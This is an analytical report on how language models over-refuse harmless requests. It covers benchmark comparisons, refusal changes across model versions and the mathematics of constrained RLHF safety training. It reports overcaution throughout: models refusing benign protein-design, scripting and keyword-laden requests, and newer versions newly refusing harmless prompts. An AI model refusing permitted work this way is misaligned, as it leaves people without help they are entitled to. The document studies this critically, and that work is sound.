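Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard subset and the toxic prompts. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 means the two rates rank the models identically. Models that refused more toxic prompts generally also refused more safe ones, and Cui and colleagues conclude that most models show a trade-off between safety and avoiding over-refusal.

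This correlation compares models, so it reveals little about individual prompts. Suppose three models refuse 10, 20 and 30 of the same 100 harmless prompts, and the stricter models also refuse more of the harmful ones. The correlation is then 1, regardless of which harmless prompts each model refuses. The three models agree on 80 of the harmless prompts if each stricter model refuses all those that the more lenient ones do, but on only 40 if their refusals don't overlap.

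A correlation of 0.89 doesn't mean that every model must refuse more harmless prompts in order to refuse more toxic ones. GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 and GPT-4-turbo each refused 12.7% of the hard subset, but the GPT-3.5 model refused only 62% of the toxic prompts, and Cui and colleagues found the GPT-4 models much safer.

These two models also refused different kinds of harmless prompt, as did Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2-13b, which each refused 91.0%:

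| Category | GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | GPT-4-turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Llama-2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 4.4% | 13.4% | 98.8% | 94.3% |
| Hate | 1.4% | 11.2% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Privacy | 22.2% | 16.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Sexual | 2.5% | 5.0% | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Violence | 16.2% | 16.2% | 95.9% | 91.8% |
| All ten categories | 12.7% | 12.7% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

If two models refuse different percentages of the prompts in a category, they must disagree on at least the difference between those percentages. Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2-13b therefore disagreed on at least 52% of the harmless prompts about sexual topics, despite their identical overall rates. This method gives only a minimum, because models with equal rates can still refuse different prompts. The two GPT models both refused 16.2% of the violence prompts, but these could be the same prompts or entirely different ones.

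Answering this question requires responses to individual prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page has them for 26 models on 300 prompts, half of them harmless and half toxic. It scores each model by the share of all 300 prompts it handled correctly. Llama-3-70b and Qwen1.5-7B both scored 0.77, so each got 69 prompts wrong. The page doesn't report how many prompts both models got wrong, and no published analysis appears to, although anyone could count them from the released responses.

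Combining the two halves also gives a model the same score, 0.5, whether it refuses all 300 prompts or answers all of them. Llama-2-70b scored 0.5. It probably refused nearly everything, because it refused 96% of the hard subset in the original tests.

### Refusing the right requests

Consider two models tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall refusal rate | Discrimination |
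|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50% | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 50% | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |

Youden's J, in the last column, distinguishes a useful safeguard from one that refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones, which the overall refusal rate can't do. It is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. J is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often.

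Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench, the set of 141 protein-design prompts from May 2026, around this comparison. They organised the prompts into 47 groups of three, in which the task stays the same and the target changes. For example, one group asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version, where the research could be useful or dangerous.

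Official risk classifications determine each prompt's tier. The borderline tier covers organisms that need a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Reasonable people don't necessarily disagree about the prompts in this tier.

Matching helps separate the perceived risk of the target from the difficulty or sensitivity of the task. If a model treats the benign and dual-use versions in a set alike, that set contributes nothing to J. But the versions can differ in more than the target. In the binding example, the dual-use version also asks for tighter binding and names a different computer program. Those details could explain a different decision within one set, so averages over many sets are more reliable.

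Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 positive controls, prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. These prompts explicitly ask for help making something more harmful and give no defensive or medical purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused them at least 95% of the time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts, so their low over-refusal rates don't indicate good judgement.

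The controls allow a second version of J. The main version compares refusals of dual-use and benign prompts, and the second compares refusals of the controls and benign prompts. Here are seven of the models, with their ranks among all 19:

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Controls refused | J, dual-use | J, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% (1st) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 (13th) | 0.09 (15th) |
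| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% (2nd) | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 (7th) | 0.23 (12th) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% (joint 3rd) | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 (3rd) | 0.67 (6th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% (6th) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 (6th) | 0.42 (11th) |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% (7th) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 (1st) | 0.97 (1st) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% (8th) | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 (5th) | 0.06 (16th) |
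| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% (10th) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 (8th) | 0.92 (2nd) |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often overall but hardly distinguished between the tiers. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and distinguished between them best on both measures.

The two versions of J rate Gemini 3.1 Pro differently because it refused almost all of the controls but few of the dual-use prompts. That is a failing only if it should have refused the dual-use prompts, which describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would need to judge which refusals of these prompts were warranted. The main version of J counts all such refusals as correct, so it assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether these requests should be refused.

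GPT-5.4 Mini, oddly, refused dual-use research more often than openly harmful requests. The scoring may partly explain this. A panel of judge models labelled the main responses, while a simpler program searched the control responses for refusal phrases. When the two methods were compared on 150 prompts, the program missed four hedged refusals and made no other errors. GPT-5.4 Mini often deflected dual-use requests instead of declining them outright, so the program may have missed some of its control refusals.

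J is a better summary than the refusal rate, but it is still a population-level measure. Suppose a third model in the earlier example also refuses 90 harmful and 10 harmless requests. It has the same J as Model A, 0.8, yet the two could disagree on up to 40 of the 200 requests. A developer that targeted J would have a reason to prefer both models to Model B, but no reason to prefer one set of ten wrongly refused requests to the other.

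### What distinguishes the harmless requests that models refuse

Some refusals of benign prompts follow a recognisable pattern. Before running their test, Weidener and colleagues ranked eight kinds of task by how directly someone could act on the answer. The four Anthropic models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme, even though all of these requests involved ordinary human proteins. Refusal rates mostly rose with the ranking, although three tasks in the middle were in reverse order. This is consistent with a policy of taking more care with more practical help, which would be some reason for a refusal. But Weidener and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, so they couldn't rule out that the models were simply reacting to keywords.

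GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write bioinformatics scripts across all three risk tiers combined, whereas Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 47% to 48%. The three Claude models' overall refusal rates were within ten percentage points of GPT-5.5's, but they could have matched its decisions on at most about half of the scripting requests.

Weidener and colleagues also correlated the models' refusals prompt by prompt. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini fell into the same cluster as the Anthropic models, despite refusing much less often, because their refusals rose with risk in a similar way. DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with those of all four Anthropic models, at −0.23 to −0.33. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as two irreconcilable ways of deciding what to refuse, which seems too strong because DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.3% of the time, or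 about two responses in 705. The correlation probably depends on empty or truncated replies that this analysis counted as refusals.

Wording can also affect a decision when it shouldn't. *Defensive Refusal Bias* used 2,390 real examples from a college competition in which teams defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested AI agents on biology tasks and also found that refusals tracked the surface language of a request. The agents refused a significant share of routine work and missed many threats that testers had concealed.

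Pu and colleagues found triggers that are even harder to justify. Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and to "ians", a fragment found in words such as "musicians". The evidence is indirect because it comes from the small classifiers that imitated these models, and some triggers may be specific to the classifiers. But refusing a request because it contains a word fragment would be as arbitrary as refusing it because it has an odd number of words.

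### Which refusals change between versions

Weidener and colleagues tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same prompts and counted a prompt as refused if the model refused it in most of five attempts. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same overall refusal rate, 75.0%, and made the same decision on all 141 prompts.

Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign and two borderline, and it answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The overall refusal rate rose by 15.9 percentage points, or about 22 prompts, so the number of changed decisions was close to the minimum needed to produce that rise. The dual-use refusal rate was already 100%, so the extra refusals could not raise it, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

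These results are evidence that models with the same score can refuse the same requests. But the agreement may come more from filtering than from the models. A content filter produced all of the Anthropic models' refusals on the positive controls, and 99.8% of their refusals in the main test had the same recorded reason, "safety policy". If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ran behind the same filter, they could agree perfectly even if the models would have behaved differently without it.

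An updated leaderboard from Weidener and colleagues adds Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts, down from 77% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 refused almost the same share of benign prompts (58%), but only 52% of borderline prompts, compared with 93% for Opus 4.8. Two of the three judge models had changed before Opus 4.8 was tested, so small differences mean little. The leaderboard doesn't list which benign prompts Opus 4.7 refused and Opus 4.8 didn't.

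Developers' own reports give much less detail about over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a chart to support its claim of a Pareto improvement, but the text gives no over-refusal percentage. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card describes the model's safety and tone as similar to Gemini 3.6 Flash's, "with low unjustified refusals". The company reports safety results as changes from an earlier model. In its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for instance, the text safety score differs from Gemini 3.0 Pro's by 0.10 percentage points. On a hypothetical test of 10,000 prompts, that would be a net change of ten responses, which could mean that ten changed, or that 510 changed in one direction and 500 in the other.

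For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. According to Interconnects, classifiers switched to an older model in under 5% of sessions. Outside testers got higher numbers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model took over on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures can all be correct, because they describe different sets of requests, and some count the classifiers' decisions while others count the model's own. A biologist would learn little about their chances of getting an answer from the figure for all sessions.

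Anthropic later adjusted the classifiers for Fable 5.1 so that they wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Like the comparisons from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, this one gives only totals and doesn't identify any request whose outcome changed. Even without publishing the prompts, developers could report how many requests a new version newly refuses and how many it newly answers. On RefusalBench, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

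## How does training on an average decide a single borderline response?

A developer can train a model to make an average as high as possible, or stop once the average meets a set target, such as refusing under 1% of harmless requests. Suppose each of 1,000 requests has one response with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. The model can average 1 only by giving the better response every time, but it can average 0.9 by giving the worse response to any 100 of the requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises an average, so in the ideal case it determines the response to every request, including the borderline ones.

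### The ideal result of RLHF

Written out, the RLHF objective is the average over prompts x of

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The trained model gives response y with probability π(y|x), the reference model (usually the fine-tuned version) gives it with probability π_ref(y|x), r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The second sum is zero if the two models have the same probabilities for that prompt, and positive otherwise.

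Each prompt contributes its own term. If the model's probabilities for one prompt can change without affecting another prompt, the average is highest when every term is at its highest. To find that point for one prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective turns the prompt's term into

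β ln Z(x) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]

The first part doesn't depend on the trained model. The second part subtracts nothing if π equals π* and a positive amount otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version that includes a limit on harm.

Now suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, refusing and answering. The odds of refusing are then the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(a/β), where a is the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering. With even reference odds and β = 0.1, the results are:

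| Reward advantage of refusing | Judges who would prefer refusing | Probability that the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 62% |
| −0.05 | 49% | 38% |
| −1.0 | 27% | 0.005% |

The middle column comes from the formula that links reward differences to judges' preferences. When judges are almost evenly split, a scoring error of 0.1 can move the refusal probability from 62% to 38%. When the advantage is 1.0, the same error leaves the probability at about 99.99%. Small scoring errors therefore reverse only close cases, and two reward models could plausibly differ by 0.1 on such a case.

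A smaller β pushes the probability of refusal closer to 0 or 1, even when the reward model scores the two responses almost equally. At β = 0.01, the model refuses 99.3% of the time if refusal has an advantage of 0.05, and 0.7% of the time if it has a disadvantage of 0.05. A user who repeated the request would nearly always get the same response, but that response would still depend on a small difference in the reward model's scores.

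The trained model also keeps much of the reference model's tendencies when the rewards are close. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 90% of the time. If refusing earns 0.05 less reward than complying, the trained model still refuses 85% of the time (with β at 0.1 again). If refusing earns 1.0 less, it refuses only 0.04% of the time.

Real training falls short of this ideal. All prompts share the same weights, so changing one response can change others, and training samples only a few responses to each prompt. The objective also barely penalises errors on borderline prompts. If the ideal refusal probability is 62% and the model refuses 38% of the time, that prompt's term in the objective falls by about 0.012. Reversing the decision when the advantage is 1.0 lowers the term by about 1.0, roughly 80 times as much. A model can therefore be very close to the best possible average while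 many of its borderline responses are far from ideal.

### Adding a limit on average harm

An expected safety constraint limits average harm over all prompts, not harm on each prompt. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm data. The cost model is meant to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative.

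Dai and colleagues first aimed to maximise average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. They considered this hard to guarantee for all possible responses, so they limited the average cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for relaxing the constraint.

Safe RLHF subtracts λ times the cost from the reward during training. The multiplier λ rises when average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Dai and colleagues applied the method three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses and 2.45% of the final model's as harmful. The researchers also tried seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one.

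The ideal result has the same form as before, with r − λc in place of r, where c is the cost. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a "shadow price" for harm, and the same price applies to every prompt. In this example, the reference odds are even, β is 0.1, and the price rises from 0.95 to 1.05:

| Request | Extra helpfulness of answering | Extra harm of answering | Refusal at price 0.95 | Refusal at price 1.05 |
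|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 1 | 2 | 99.99% | 99.998% |
| Borderline | 1 | 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Almost harmless | 1 | 0.1 | 0.012% | 0.013% |

A slightly stricter limit barely affects the clear cases but reverses the usual response to the borderline one. Chittepu and colleagues prove that as λ rises, average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If the model can only answer or refuse, that variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in cost, where p is the probability of refusing. p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prompt that the model refuses half the time and about 0.0001 for one that it refuses 99.99% of the time. The model's responses to borderline prompts therefore change first, especially if answering would be much more harmful than refusing.

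The penalty weight on harm also depends on the other prompts in the training set. Suppose a developer adds many prompts that the model already handles very safely. Average harm falls, so the penalty weight can fall too, perhaps from 1.05 to 0.95. The model now refuses the borderline request 38% of the time instead of 62%, although the request is the same. Here the average target causes an arbitrary change, because the number of easy prompts in a dataset is no reason to answer the borderline request more often.

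The ideal policy treats identical cases alike. In the earlier example of 300 interchangeable questions about locks, the developer stopped training when the model refused 90 of them. If the ideal policy had to average 90 refusals, it would refuse each with a probability of 30%. Training would not single out any question, but whether a particular user got an answer would depend on sampling.

### How safe responses can offset unsafe ones

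Suppose a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), and warn that it can leave some responses unsafe while others are too restrictive.

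Their method, RePO, replaces negative costs with zero. The two costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the very safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one. In each training batch, RePO optimises safe responses only for helpfulness. For unsafe responses, it also applies a penalty proportional to the cost. The multiplier on this penalty never falls, though the researchers cap it.

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the expected constraint did not make it safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

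| Model and method | Average cost | Safe, according to cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, original | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | n/a |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | n/a |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
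| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below zero, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO lowered both the average cost and the share of unsafe responses, so some of the improvement may reflect stronger pressure towards safety. The Alpaca comparison is clearer because the two methods had similar average costs, but Safe RLHF left 9.4% of responses unsafe and RePO left 3.9%. However, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca had already been released by its developers, so its training may have differed in other ways.

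The cost model that scored these responses also guided training, so GPT-4's judgements are a useful check, although they cover a different set of prompts. Both measures count a refusal as safe, so they can't show whether RePO refused more harmless requests. But its higher helpfulness scores suggest that it didn't achieve safety just by refusing.

### Why not limit the cost of every response?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend constraints on the average. They argue that enforcing safety on each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, making the optimisation "brittle". Their method applies a fixed penalty only when average cost exceeds a threshold. They prove that with a large enough penalty, the best policy's average cost exceeds the threshold by at most a chosen small amount.

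Pandit and colleagues use cost scores from 0 to 1, so a very safe response can't lower the average with a score of −10, but safe responses can still offset unsafe ones on a smaller scale. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, eight responses that score 0 can offset one that scores 0.9. Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, arguing that jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around safeguards) call for guarantees in each instance, but their own guarantee also covers only the average.

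The objection about brittleness applies most directly to a strict rule that every response must be safe. RePO uses a softer penalty that grows with the size of each violation. But a large multiplier can still make borderline decisions very sensitive to errors in the cost model. Suppose answering is 0.5 more helpful than refusing, a refusal has a cost of 0, the reference odds are even and β is 0.1:

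| Cost of answering | Refusal with an ordinary price of 1 | Refusal with a per-response multiplier of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| +0.05 | 1.1% | 99.3% |

With the per-response penalty, a scoring error of 0.1 changes an almost certain answer into an almost certain refusal. The multiplier of 20 is hypothetical, but strict enforcement requires a large one. Errors in scores near zero, the line between safe and unsafe, are also common enough to matter. Dai and colleagues found that their combined cost model correctly classified about 86% of responses as safe or unsafe. A per-response penalty can thus reduce the number of unsafe responses while making some borderline refusals more arbitrary.

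Another approach keeps the limit on average cost but gives more certainty that the model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, HC-RLHF, which adds a safety margin during training based on how much costs vary. It then tests the trained model on separate data and releases it only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is below the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

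In 30 trials that allowed a 10% chance of failure, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. In a single trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met only the three most lenient. But HC-RLHF's guarantee doesn't cover individual responses. Suppose half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of +5. In a test of 4,000 responses, the upper bound on its average cost would be about −2.35, so the model would pass with a limit of zero even though half its responses exceed that limit.

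Some researchers limit the number or severity of bad cases instead of the average. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint, which caps the share of safety examples that become much worse during fine-tuning. The paper proves that limiting the average doesn't achieve this. For instance, 9% of examples could each deteriorate by 1.1 while the average deterioration stays below 0.1.

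Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method on maths training data heavily mixed with harmful examples. With one Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses from 35.0% to 63.7%, while the chance constraint kept it at 36.0%. The constrained model also learned less, scoring 26.7% on the maths problems compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step takes roughly twice as long with the method. Their main setting allowed 5% of safety examples to exceed the threshold. This is itself a population-level target, and it doesn't specify which 5%.

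In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the full distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Their method, RAD, can give extra weight to the worst responses. One version that does this produced 97% safe responses, against 93% for Safe RLHF, though its responses beat Safe RLHF's less often on helpfulness. Averages hide severe cases outside language models too. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found that when simulated agents performed navigation tasks, costs in the worst 10% of episodes could reach 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget even when the average cost was within it.

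RAD still pools the costs from all prompts into one distribution. If two prompts swapped costs, so that the first became unsafe and the second safe, the distribution would stay the same. Both outcomes would therefore satisfy the safety constraint equally well, although their helpfulness rewards might differ.

### What a 60% win-rate leaves open

A win-rate can also be either a quantity to maximise or a level to reach. If a developer maximises the win-rate against a fixed opponent, with the usual penalty for drifting, the probability of winning replaces the reward in the ideal formula. The advantage of refusing over answering is then the share of judges who prefer refusing minus 0.5. With even reference odds and β = 0.1, a 51% preference for refusing gives about 53% refusal, and a 73% preference gives about 91%. This objective also fixes the response probabilities for every prompt, though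 they are less extreme than with the ordinary reward.

Stopping training at a 60% win rate determines much less about individual responses because, as with a refusal rate, a model can reach it by winning on many different sets of prompts. Two models that each beat the same opponent on 600 of 1,000 prompts could have opposite results on as many as 800 of them.

Ties add further possibilities. Pandit and colleagues had people compare their model's responses with those of Safe RLHF and two versions of SACPO, a method that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. They used 1,172 prompts and counted each tie as half a win:

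| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness against SACPO | 695 | 461 | 16 | 60.0% |
| Harmlessness against Safe RLHF | 677 | 455 | 40 | 59.5% |
| Helpfulness against P-SACPO | 432 | 258 | 482 | 57.4% |
| Harmlessness against SACPO | 554 | 509 | 109 | 51.9% |
| Harmlessness against P-SACPO | 127 | 97 | 948 | 51.3% |

The last two win-rates are nearly the same, but the judges had a preference in 91% of the comparisons with SACPO and only 19% of those with P-SACPO. A developer who saw only the win-rates couldn't tell a model that was better about half the time and worse about half the time from one that was usually just as good.

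A judge can also miss a change in how a model weighs harm. In tests of Lagrangian reward augmentation, Chittepu and colleagues sampled several responses from a Llama model and kept the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for harm, weighted at 0, 0.6 or 2.0. Separate reward and cost models identified highly harmful responses at a weight of 0, but GPT-4o-mini's average ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed across the three weights.

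GPT-4o-mini's two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, so GPT-4o-mini may have been rating overall quality both times. If a developer relied on this judge, models with very different policies on borderline requests could all reach the same target.

### Is the unevenness random or systematic?

The ideal formula has no random term, so the same reference model, scores, β and weight on the average target always give the same probabilities. Two similar requests can still get different treatment because their scores differ for no good reason, and these differences may be systematic.

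Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to sensitive words even in harmless responses. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response was to call a locksmith or wait. People labelled this safe, but the cost model scored it 0.80, and any score above zero counts as unsafe. An error like this would push every model trained with that cost model in the same direction, so retraining with a new seed might never reveal it.

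In a larger test, the same cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, although people judged at least 714 to be safe. This is much worse than the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. The new prompts included jailbreaks, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that the two tests may have used the scores differently. The individual examples are better evidence of sensitivity to keywords than the overall error rate.

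The choice of which responses annotators compare can also introduce chance. Cost models usually learn from pairs, and five responses to one prompt produce ten pairs but only five safe-or-unsafe labels. Even if all five responses are safe, training on the pairs pushes up the cost score of the least safe one. Pandit and colleagues show in a small example that this effect can outweigh the label and give a safe response a positive (unsafe) score. The same response could have received a negative score if annotators had compared it with worse ones.

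HC-RLHF leaves out the safe-or-unsafe labels and trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the cost of every response to one prompt wouldn't change any of these comparisons, so the data don't determine where zero lies for each prompt. With a fixed weight on cost, the shift wouldn't change the ideal response to that prompt either, because the costs of refusing and answering would rise equally. But it would raise the average cost, and the developer might then need a higher weight to meet the limit. If so, the model would refuse more borderline requests about other subjects because of a shift that no annotator had judged.

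## Do the same requests get refused when training is repeated?

In the ideal formula for RLHF, the response probabilities for a prompt depend on the reference model and the reward scores. Chance affects both, so a developer who repeats training with the same data and settings gets a slightly different reference model and slightly different scores. Researchers have measured the effect of this variation by repeating one stage of training while keeping the others fixed.

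### Reward models trained on the same judgements

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, which ranged from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

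The 25 models performed about equally well on familiar data. For conversations with an assistant, the largest models agreed with human preferences 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

The reward models agreed less about new responses. Eisenstein and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt, which the reward models scored. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different responses more than half the time. This happened at every model size, both for the assistant conversations and for summaries of Reddit posts. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often.

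Different favourites among 16 responses may reflect only a minor disagreement. Two random picks would differ 94% of the time, and several of the responses may have been about equally good. The favourites could also both be answers, or both be refusals.

The disagreement did carry over to the model trained on the scores. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarising model with RLHF, they regularly checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked its summaries. The rankings grew less similar as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The summarising model had adapted to the particular reward model used to train it, so training with a reward model from another seed would presumably have led to different summaries. However, none of the three tasks was about refusals.

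Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models' scores for one response, a correct answer about who created Superman, varied widely. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that reward models are unreliable and propose a training method that relies less on uncertain scores.

But raw scores can vary without any disagreement about which response is better, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes no comparison. Here are four hypothetical reward models, with even reference odds and β = 0.1:

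| Reward model | Score for refusing | Score for answering | Probability that the trained model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.05 | 38% |
| B | 4.00 | 4.05 | 38% |
| C | 1.00 | 1.20 | 12% |
| D | 1.05 | 1.00 | 62% |

A and B give very different scores but lead to the same behaviour. C ranks the responses in the same order as A but scores them further apart, which leads to fewer refusals. D is the only one that scores refusing higher, although its scores are almost the same as A's.

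Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. Banerjee and colleagues' mathematical model instead treats the errors in different scores as independent, which excludes a shift shared by all responses to a prompt. Researchers would need each of the ten reward models' scores for both a refusal and an answer to the same request to find out how often the models would reverse a borderline decision.

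### Fine-tuning with a different seed

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two existing open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on general question-and-answer data that contained no safety questions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used another model to judge which requests each model had fulfilled.

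Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every combination, but the size of the effect depended on the seed. It varied most in a Llama model after four passes through the data, where the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a net difference of about 40 requests. Fraser and colleagues report only overall scores, so the two models at the ends of that range could have disagreed on anywhere from 40 to nearly 200 requests. The tests also seem to have been run at temperature 0.7, so sampling noise may account for some of the range.

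López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured refusals of harmless requests too. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. For three versions of the training data, they ran the training with two different seeds and tested the model after each of 12 passes. These were the largest differences between the seeds:

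| Measure | Largest difference between seeds |
|---|---|
| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | 8.0 points |
| Refusals of harmless political prompts, from matched pairs | 6.5 points |
| Refusals of harmful political prompts, main test | 4.1 points |
| Refusals of harmful political prompts, from matched pairs | 3.1 points |
| Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks | 2.3 points |

The two measures of over-refusal were the least stable. XSTest is a small, and therefore noisier, test with only 250 safe prompts, so a difference of 8 points is 20 prompts. But the matched pairs had 1,539 harmless prompts and 1,539 harmful ones, and the refusal rate still varied about twice as much on the harmless prompts as on the harmful ones.

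A likelier explanation is that rates near 0% or 100% can't vary much between seeds. At the end of training, the models refused 87% to 96% of the harmful prompts in the matched pairs, averaged over the two seeds. Refusal rates on the harmless prompts depended heavily on the training data. The seeds differed by 3.1 points where that rate was about 64% and by 0.4 points where it was about 2%.

These differences are rough estimates because there were only two seeds, and López-Ávila and colleagues describe the comparison as a sensitivity check. The choice of training data had a much larger effect. At the end of training, models refused 3% of the safe XSTest prompts when trained on one version of the data and 70% when trained on another.

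### Repeating pretraining

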